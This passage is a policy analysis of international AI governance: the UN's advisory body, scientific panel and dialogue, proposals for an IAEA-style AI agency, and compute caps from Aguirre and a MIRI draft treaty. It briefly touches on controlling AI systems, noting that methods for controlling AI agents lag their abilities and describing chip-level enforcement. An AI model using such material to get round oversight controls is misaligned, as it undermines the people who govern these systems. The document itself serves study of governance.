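In October 2023 Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies and universities. They included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Zhang Linghan, a leading figure in Chinese AI policy, and Gill. Gill had explained the plan to the Associated Press a few weeks earlier. Peltz (2023), in *The UN’s tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, reports him saying that officials were "very consciously" mixing governments with outsiders because the UN needed to involve companies, civil society and technologists meaningfully. He added that consensus among many players takes time while technology moves fast, so the UN had to become more agile. Asked what international talks on AI should produce, he put a common understanding of the risks first.

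The members published an interim report that December. They listed the functions that international governance might need to perform, from assessing the science (the easiest) to enforcing norms (the hardest), but did not choose an institution. They wanted regular scientific reports like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and more help for poorer countries. They also imagined "a 'distributed-CERN' for AI", as quoted by the Peace Research Center Prague. CERN is the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of its machines, so the comparison suggests pooled research without inspections.

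The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and several other light arrangements, including a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, but not an agency. It added that if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", states might have to consider "a more robust international institution with monitoring, reporting, verification, and enforcement powers". It set no threshold for this and named no one to judge whether the world had reached it. The wording allows for an agency later, but a government that does not want one can always say that the risks are not yet serious or concentrated enough.

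States took up the two lightest proposals that same month in the Global Digital Compact, adopted with the wider Pact for the Future. Gill had told the Carnegie Council that the model was the UN's compacts on refugees and migration, which states had used to update their norms without writing a treaty. The Compact is not legally binding. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, then adopted the text without a vote. The same objection would have blocked the text in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

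### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact only committed states to creating a panel and a dialogue. In August 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, setting the terms for both and limiting them to non-military uses of AI.

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Task | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body, 2023–2024 | 39 people chosen by Guterres | Advise on international governance of AI | Members issued their own reports, without government approval |
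| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | All UN members | Set shared aims for digital technology | Adopted without a vote, not binding |
| Independent International Scientific Panel | 40 experts with three-year terms | Assess the evidence every year | Experts write the report, without government approval |
| Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies, scientists and campaigners | Exchange views and experience | No binding decisions; the co-chairs sum up |

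Guterres proposed the panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members come from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the panel. They presented their first report to the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel found the United States held about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The panel also found that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence. However, Business Standard reports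 that the panel favoured independent, standardised testing by third parties, as in aviation and medicine, which most readers would call a recommendation.

Before the Dialogue, its organisers spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computing and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. Gill's office ran the secretariat with two UN agencies, one for telecommunications and one for education, science and culture. "AI is too consequential to be shaped by a few", he told the delegates, according to Johnson in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

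Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a later expert discussion called the Dialogue the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Why states accepted a panel before an agency

A scientific panel requires very little of governments. Its members read published work, so no government has to open a laboratory or data centre, and no company has to hand over a model. States also did not need to agree on a definition of dangerous AI first, because the experts can study the whole field and debate its boundaries as they go. An agency with inspectors would have needed agreement on both access and the definition before it opened.

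A panel also offers more than an agency would to most UN members, which have no frontier AI company. Business Standard cites a UN count of 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. For those countries, having a panel and an open meeting is already a gain. An agency that inspected a few American and Chinese companies would reassure these countries, but it would not give them the skills and computing power they ranked first.

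The vote on the panel's members shows the General Assembly's other advantage, which is that it can act without consensus when it doesn't need an objector's cooperation. The Assembly could appoint forty scientists against the wishes of the United States, and they could start work the next day. It could also create an inspectorate over American objections, but the inspectors would not get into the American laboratories that matter most.

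### Guterres's two requests

Guterres made his two requests within days of each other in July 2023. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he said he wanted a new UN body for the technology. In his policy paper *New Agenda for Peace*, he asked states to conclude by 2026 a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight. In October he repeated the treaty request with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, and they called on governments to "act now to preserve human control over the use of force", Human Rights Watch reports.

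Guterres told the Council that AI differed from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because powerful models were already widely available and could cross borders almost without trace, and because private companies led the field. But he said the world already had "entry points" for governing AI, and the first he named was the Geneva principles on autonomous weapons, according to an excerpt in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*. Like Gill, he cited the Geneva talks as proof that states could agree on something, although campaigners had left the same talks complaining about the consensus rule.

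He was much more exact about weapons, specifying a binding treaty, roughly what it should prohibit, and the year. States took up the date in the CCW's 2023 mandate but left out the treaty. At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, governments agreed to work on an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC appealed again, saying "this year must mark a turning point", Fortune (2026) reports. The review conference that November extended the weapons talks by two years without agreeing on a treaty.

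Guterres set no deadline for his request on AI. He asked for a body that would support countries, reduce risks, and "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", in the wording Statista gives. By late 2026 he had a panel that assesses risks and a forum where countries can ask for support, but nobody had agreed on any monitoring mechanisms for a body to administer.

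On paper, Guterres's AI request did better than his weapons request. It led to two new bodies in three years, while the weapons request led to a further mandate to talk. Much of the difference comes from how he framed them. He set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a weapons treaty, but described the AI body so loosely that the request could count as partly met once a committee convened. Neither request had produced binding limits, and the weapons talks had arguably gone further toward them, since delegates there were at least debating the text of possible rules.

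The Assembly had excluded military AI from the new bodies' mandates, but Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his speech opening the Dialogue in July 2026.

### No access to the laboratories

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, makes the most pointed criticism of these bodies. Accascina writes that the UN deals with AI only after it leaves the laboratory. The UN directs AI towards development goals and monitors its effects on society, but it has no technical staff who can examine a company's work and no arrangement for evaluating training runs. Britain and the United States have institutes that test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina asks why everyone else should go without the reassurance these two governments get.

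The panel's first report supports his view. In it, the panel's members noted that developers largely design the current safety tests themselves, which leaves governments dependent on what companies choose to disclose. The panel has the same problem because it relies on published research.

The reply, which follows from what Gill has said since 2023, is that states will not give anyone powers over AI until they agree on what it can do. Governments that disagree about the danger will not agree on a remedy, and a weak agency set up in haste might discredit the idea of international oversight. Climate policy offers some support for this view, since governments created the IPCC in 1988 and signed a framework treaty on climate change four years later, after the panel's first assessment.

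The analogy does not hold for access to evidence. Climate scientists could measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the best evidence about frontier models is held by the companies that build them. The scientists on the panel also described an "evidence dilemma," in which it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear enough to justify rules. Their warning weakens the case for waiting for their assessments before making rules.

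Accascina himself proposes a compromise. He admires the IAEA and points out that Washington and Moscow accepted it after years in which such an arrangement looked impossible, but he would not start with an agency. He would have the UN assemble a small evaluation unit from its existing staff and computing facilities, and invite the companies to extend to it the agreements they honour in London and Washington. The unit would have no powers, so it would fit Gill's sequence of gathering evidence before making law, and its staff would see more than published papers. It would still need the companies and their governments to grant it access, and Accascina concedes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in doing so.

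## Proposals for an agency modelled on the IAEA

In May 2023 The Elders asked world leaders for "a new global architecture" to manage AI, drawing on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They wanted one or more governments to ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission write a treaty creating a "new international AI safety agency". The eleven signatories included Mary Robinson and Ban Ki-moon, who was UN Secretary-General when the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began.

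The International Law Commission is a group of 34 lawyers, elected by the Assembly, who draft treaties for governments to consider. The Assembly can give it work by majority vote, so one objector could not have stopped the request. But the commission is slow. It took up a treaty on crimes against humanity in 2014 and finished its draft in 2019. Governments then argued in the Assembly's legal committee until late 2024, when they agreed to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029. That committee by custom decides by consensus, so the route The Elders chose could well have run into the same problem as the talks in Geneva. No government appears to have made the request.

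The Elders' cautionary example was the internet, whose permissive regulation they considered unfit for AI. Their statement did not mention Geneva or autonomous weapons. They co-sponsored the New York forum on autonomous weapons in September 2026, more than three years after the statement, so they too took up frontier AI before autonomous weapons.

Others suggested an agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023, including Guterres and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Few of the early proposals specified which parts of the IAEA to copy.

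### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 under the slogan "Atoms for Peace". The United States drafted a statute with a small group of allies and uranium suppliers, and later brought in the Soviet Union and India. A conference of 81 states adopted the statute unanimously in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957. Under Article II, the agency promotes atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and ensures, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose.

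A country that joins the IAEA opens itself to inspection only by signing a separate safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspectors only at particular sites.

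The inspectors' basic work is an audit. Each facility lists its nuclear material, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets out what the list contains: the type of material, how much there is, where it is, its form (such as pellets, powder or gas) and any changes since the last report. Inspectors check the list by counting, weighing and sampling, and the agency draws up a balance:

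*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 90 and finds 506 at the end of the period. It should have 510, so 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. Since no measurement is exact, the agency has to judge whether ordinary error could explain the gap.

The agency measures a gap against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so the 4 missing kilograms would be half a significant quantity. For uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, and 75 kilograms if it is low-enriched and would need further enrichment first. The agency also aims to detect a loss sooner when the material is closer to use in a weapon, within about a month for separated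 plutonium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

Between inspections, the agency relies on seals and cameras. It can also request a special inspection if it considers the information from routine inspections insufficient, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations to AI. A balanced ledger shows that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete, because a government may have left out a whole site. The IAEA learned the importance of this distinction in Iraq, where inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that the government had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly.

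In response, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A government that accepts it also declares activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing, and lets inspectors into undeclared sites at short notice. But the protocol is voluntary, so the states that cause the most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

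Suspected breaches go to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats belong to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each country on the board has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. The board can impose few penalties itself, but it can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. The board voted 27 to 3 in February 2006 to report Iran to the Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

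### What would correspond in AI

Krawec compares 24 of the agency's verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, takes the larger step of designing an agency. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of the technology. The table matches the main parts of nuclear safeguards with their nearest counterparts. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.)

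| Part | Nuclear safeguards | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Plutonium and uranium | Advanced chips and model weights | Inspectors can count chips, but weights can be copied |
| Danger level | A significant quantity | An amount of training compute, or a test result | Better software gets the same ability from less compute |
| Facility | Reactors, enrichment plants and stores | Large data centres | The same building can train a frontier model or run a shop's website |
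| Declaration | A list of all nuclear material | A list of hardware and notice of large training runs | No international body has the power to demand one |
| Inspection | Weighing, sampling, seals and cameras | Data centre audits and model tests | No instrument measures what a model can do |
| Breach | Missing material or an undeclared site | An undeclared training run or a release without required tests | Nobody can recall weights once they are public |

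The mismatch in the first row is the hardest to repair. The balance equation works because plutonium that leaves a plant is no longer there. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company's inventory is still correct. The inventory also stays correct when a company publishes its weights on purpose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, notes that this risk has no direct parallel in nuclear history. The equation does work for chips, which is why many advocates of an agency want to monitor chips and limit FLOP.

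Problems with the danger level would emerge more slowly. The IAEA set its figure for the amount of plutonium in a bomb after the relevant physics and engineering had settled. An AI agency would have to keep revising its threshold as developers found cheaper ways to train models, and each revision would bring new objectors.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but AI capabilities have no equivalent, so an agency that copied the IAEA might have its form without its ability to verify anything. Belfield's reply is to monitor the training process, because a finished model is intangible but training a frontier model takes a huge, expensive and visible installation. This would show an inspector that somebody is training something large, but not whether the result will be dangerous.

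Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than critics often suggest. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which resembles the IAEA, already inspects commercial chemical plants. But governments are cautious about exposing companies' secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect proprietary information and partly because it thought violators could still hide their work. Krawec therefore proposes that companies send their hardware lists to the agency in confidence, as governments do with nuclear declarations.

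Of the three tools she discusses at length, these lists are the closest to the core of IAEA safeguards, but she rates them as hardly feasible for now because they require an agency with the power to demand them. Wider voluntary reporting by companies gets a middling score, and a public database gets the highest. Both could start soon without an agency. The database would be modelled on one the IAEA uses internally, whose software searches the web for news, scientific papers and company announcements and adds new items twice a day for analysts to check. Researchers could build an AI version, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without asking any government or company.

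### From one veto to several

The IAEA's board can outvote a member that objects to a decision, whereas a single party can block a decision in the CCW. In June 2011 the board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council over a reactor it had built in secret, even though Russia and China voted against. But Russia and China both have vetoes in the Council, which took no action.

Majority voting in the board also depends on earlier consent. States first had to agree on the statute that created it. Each government then decided whether to join, what kind of safeguards agreement to sign and, decades later, whether to accept the Additional Protocol. An AI agency would offer the same chances to refuse, so states would still have a veto at other stages. The United States or China could stay out if it disliked the statute, or join and still veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

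An agency would still be some improvement on the Geneva talks, where any government can block an agenda, report or mandate by withholding its consent, as Russia did repeatedly in November 2026. A member government could not block the agency's reports on its data centres this way. It would have to refuse entry to inspectors or leave the agency, and other governments would see it do so.

These rules vary widely across the five security agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied. The OPCW's 41-member council decides most matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. A member that accuses another of cheating can request an inspection at as little as twelve hours' notice. Under the convention, the accused member cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In Geneva, by contrast, inaction favours the objector. But no member requested such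 an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the president to refuse one on grounds of national security.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, is closest to the CCW because its members decide everything by consensus. Russia has used this to obstruct updates to the control lists, and other members have adopted their own controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia, since that would also take consensus.

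The START treaties between Washington and Moscow required only two governments to agree, and each side inspected the other's missiles. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet programme that violated it employed more than 50,000 people, and the outside world learned how large it was only from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989.

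Of the five, only the IAEA and the OPCW have international inspectors, and they are also the only two whose governing bodies vote. Five cases are weak evidence, and voting may not be the reason these two have inspectors. Governments that trust an arrangement enough to admit inspectors may also be more willing to risk losing a vote. Still, a consensus body with strong inspection powers would have no precedent among the five.

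Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agency give the leading AI countries permanent seats or extra decision-making power, along with seats for the rest of the world. Nuclear powers have reserved seats on the IAEA's board but cannot veto its decisions. The United States and China might want more power than that, and if it included a right to block inspections, the AI agency's board would resemble the UN Security Council.

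The IAEA's exemption for nuclear powers is a still bigger problem for proposals to copy the agency. Its compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons and don't cover the weapons programmes of the United States, Russia and China. Frontier AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China. Under the same rules, an AI agency would inspect data centres in countries such as Brazil and Austria, but could inspect American and Chinese ones only if their governments offered them. The Elders and most other advocates presumably want the reverse, which means asking the leading powers to accept more inspection of AI than they accept for nuclear weapons.

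### The case against the nuclear model

Critics most often object that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, while a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device. They add that AI develops faster, that private companies lead its development, and that governments have no shared experience like the bombing of Hiroshima to convince them of the danger. Hatz finds these points throughout the literature and accepts most of them, but she thinks the comparison is useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what has failed before and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they offer little help to anyone who wants to build the agency.

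Belfield defends the agency on the grounds that it would cover only the largest training runs, not uses of AI in farming or film-making. He also argues that its targets are more concentrated than those of nuclear controls. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. He concedes that his proposal would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

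In 2024 Belfield responded to the objection that governments lacked agreement. He argued that the main governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would resolve more of the disagreement. But a government can accept the danger without wanting foreign inspectors to deal with it. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand", according to IPS Journal.

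The time needed to set up an agency is another difficulty. A historian of the IAEA recalls in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments needed more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. Accascina counts only the four years from Eisenhower's proposal to the agency's creation and finds the precedent encouraging. Both counts stop before most of the work on safeguards was done. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Comprehensive safeguards came only with the NPT in 1970, and the protocol for undeclared sites followed in 1997.

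Belfield sees this slow growth as an advantage because governments could start small. In his plan, national AI safety institutes first test models and share their methods, which governments turn into common standards at the AI summits. The agency could begin monitoring by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and inspectors would enter data centres only in the last phase. He admits that the whole process may take years or decades. That pace suits a technology whose worst dangers arrive slowly, but people who want an agency because they fear superintelligence expect those dangers soon. The UN's Advisory Body bet instead that an agency with inspection powers could wait until the risks became graver.

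The most important objection is that countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections under the NPT in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still cites the IAEA's mix of inspections and technical assistance as a reference for AI. In Belfield's version of the bargain, which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

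According to Accascina, an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone in 2026, and the US government released it two weeks later to about a hundred American institutions. Many governments that watched this from abroad might accept inspectors in exchange for more dependable access.

But the bargain offers least to the two countries whose participation matters most. The United States already has the chips and the models. China has been under American chip restrictions for years and is trying to make its own chips, so it may doubt that any promise of access would last. Hatz draws a similar warning from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve America's lead. One of the works she reviews argues that the NPT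 became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By that reasoning, the United States and China will agree on an agency when they fear AI itself, or its spread to others, more than falling behind.

Even a good agency may not keep the peace, because governments decide how to respond to what its inspectors find. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who likes the idea of an IAEA for AI, wrote about its limits in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, during the bombing of Iran in 2025. In his view, the IAEA had largely earned its reputation for expertise and neutrality, and almost nobody doubted its main findings on Iran, yet "bombs are still falling".

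### Other models

Several writers have looked for institutions that are quicker to build or harder to block. The table compares the main candidates.

| Model | What a version for AI would do | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency (1974) | Prepare a joint emergency response | Little: emergency oil-sharing starts unless a special majority stops it |
| Financial Action Task Force (1989) | Grade countries' rules and warn others about weak ones | Block a decision if it is a member, though most listed countries are not |
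| OECD reviews on bribery | Have other governments assess each country | Block others' reports but not its own |
| Civil aviation and shipping bodies | Certify national regulators | Stay uncertified and lose business |
| Climate science panel (IPCC) | Assess the evidence | Delay or soften the agreed summary |
| START | Let two powers inspect each other | End the inspections |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Do the riskiest research together | Stay out and carry on alone |

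A former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, argues in IPS Journal that governments can set up an AI agency quickly. They created the International Energy Agency soon after the first oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, without years of bargaining over procedure, because they first settled what each body had to do. For AI, the article proposes an independent technical body like the one that serves the OECD's convention against bribery. Governments approve each assessment under that convention by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it. Of the proposed voting rules, this one best addresses the problem in the Geneva talks, since it keeps consensus but removes the veto of the country with the most at stake, although an ally could still object on that country's behalf.

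The same author cautions that the OECD also brokered a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax in 2021, which unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States in 2025. The Financial Action Task Force has been more durable because banks treat the countries on its lists as risky, so listed governments have to fix their rules or pay more to do business. Its pressure is strongest on small economies that need access to Western banks. An AI version would have the same leverage over countries that need American chips or models, but far less over the United States.

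Belfield compares his agency with an earlier proposal for an International AI Organisation, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force and the UN's aviation and shipping agencies. That organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas his agency would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. Certification is easier for governments to accept, because American inspectors, for example, could examine American companies while foreigners judged only the American system. It is also easier to cheat, since a government that wanted its companies to win could tell its inspectors to be lenient. As Belfield says, the difference is one of degree. A body that began by certifying jurisdictions could later ask to inspect data centres.

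A scientific panel needs less trust than either of them, but politics can still affect it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of an IPCC for AI but noted that the IPCC's reliance on consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates. The UN's new AI panel partly avoids this problem because its experts publish without government approval.

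Hassabis has also backed a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory for the last stages of work on artificial general intelligence. Lawfare links this to an "Island model" proposed by Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI safety institute, in which researchers would study superintelligence together in one highly secure facility. This would reduce the number of places to watch. But if the members agreed to do dangerous research only at that facility, an inspectorate would have to check that nobody was doing it elsewhere.

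Thomas Greminger, who directs a security policy centre in Geneva, cites The Elders' statement with approval but prefers a lighter framework. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, Greminger (2026) proposes that governments share definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. He calls the bar for this "rather low" because rivals need only fear the same thing. A compact could start sooner than an agency, but it would involve no inspections.

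### Who had been in Geneva

The best-known early proponents of an IAEA for AI had not worked on the Geneva weapons talks, as far as the public record shows. Altman and Hassabis run AI companies, though Hassabis signed the researchers' 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. The Elders spoke as former presidents and senior officials. Ban Ki-moon led the UN during the first years of the talks but did not take part in them. Guterres, also from outside the talks, pressed the negotiators for a treaty.

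Some people closer to the talks were more doubtful. Gill doubted in 2019 that intrusive verification suited autonomous weapons, and Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR and Patricia Lewis argued against the nuclear model for AI. These examples don't show that experience in Geneva makes people sceptical of agencies, because two or three people are too few to establish a pattern, and Afina and Lewis argued from the differences between AI and nuclear technology.

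The clearest overlap is among governments. Norway is a party to the CCW and, with Ireland, won the extra sentence on human judgment in the expert group's report of September 2026. IPS Journal reports that Norway and Finland also led more than 20 other countries in proposing an international agency to oversee frontier AI, and that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the IAEA. Norwegian diplomats know both the consensus rule in Geneva and the Oslo conferences that avoided it. If any supporter of an agency has drawn on the weapons talks, Norway is a likely candidate, but no statement by Norway making that connection has come to light.

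## Proposals for global limits on computing power

An agency needs a rule to enforce, and some people have started by proposing that nobody be allowed to train or run an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computation. Two proposals from 2025 are detailed enough to test. One is *Keep The Future Human*, an essay published that March by Aguirre (2025), the head of FLI. The other is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone.

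### Why compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time anyone has tested the finished model it may be too late. Developers can estimate the computation in advance:

*total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running*

The chips are also hard to make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory the chips use. Unlike software, which anyone can copy in seconds, a rival supply chain would take years to build and would be built in public view.

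A numerical cap also avoids the kind of dispute over how to interpret qualitative terms that took up years in Geneva, since a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP clearly exceeds a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for caps. As precedents, they cite a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and the 1922 naval treaty that limited the displacement of warships. They cite the CCW only for its early ban on blinding lasers, and they consider even that wording too weak because it would not stop anyone from accidentally building what is banned.

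Aguirre also wants limits that are "as unambiguous as possible". Of these authors, he is the most likely to have learned the value of clear limits in Geneva, because FLI has campaigned there since 2018. But he argues for caps by pointing to the chip supply chain and does not mention the weapons talks. Both proposals draw on technical studies of chip security by groups such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security. This evidence suggests that the idea came from technical governance researchers. It is unclear whether any diplomat or campaigner from Geneva has argued elsewhere for a numerical limit on these grounds.

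The Future of Life Institute has not settled on a figure for a compute limit. Its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) offered a draft for a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The draft called for "meaningful human control" and a prohibition on superintelligence, but gave no compute figure. The meeting's page includes biographies of Aguirre, MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International. At least one prominent weapons campaigner has therefore moved in the same circles as the advocates of caps, although the biographies do not show what anyone said or endorsed.

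### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre would start with two limits. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. (Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10²⁷ is a thousand times 10²⁴.) A cluster that worked at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would use up the total in

*10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.*

The speed limit is roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It applies only to running a model, so a developer could use a faster cluster to finish the largest permitted training run sooner.

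The total covers every computation that could have changed the output. It includes training the model, generating any AI-generated data it learned from, and training any larger model whose answers it learned to imitate. A developer therefore could not train a large model, use it to teach a small one, and declare only the small one's training.

The same rule restricts AI agents that work for a long time on their own. Suppose a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then runs at the maximum speed, with each step building on the last. It would use up its remaining 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days.

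However, Aguirre stops counting AI-made inputs once a person has made "a significant change" to them. Somebody would have to decide how much editing is significant, and a company could pay people to do just enough of it. If the count depends on human involvement, a cap on computation still requires someone to judge that involvement, a problem familiar to diplomats in Geneva.

He would introduce the caps in stages. The US government would ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, urge other governments to do the same, and warn that it might lift the pause if those governments refused. Within about a year, companies would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers would have to build controls into their chips. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip plants would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA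 to oversee it. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would have trouble buying advanced chips.

Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. Several governments could share this role, so that the chips would run only if enough of them agreed. The governor could also restrict which chips connect to each other and check a chip's location by timing its replies. A chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

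Aguirre does not expect the caps to be enough. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and doubts that any cap, unless very low, would prevent AI capable of serious social disruption. He therefore also proposes strict legal liability and licensing for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Applying these rules to systems just below the caps would require defining those three terms, so the caps only postpone the argument over definitions.

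### The draft superintelligence agreement

The MIRI draft has fifteen articles and much lower limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses.

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, use approved techniques, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
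| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The international technical body that runs the system could make exceptions for safe uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so Article II uses the computing limits instead, and any unauthorised training above them counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

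**Chip registration.** Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A building could hold two standard eight-chip servers without exceeding the limit, but not three. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected, and it would be updated at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

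The limit of 16 chips comes from how long an illegal training run would take on them. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of it:

*16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second*

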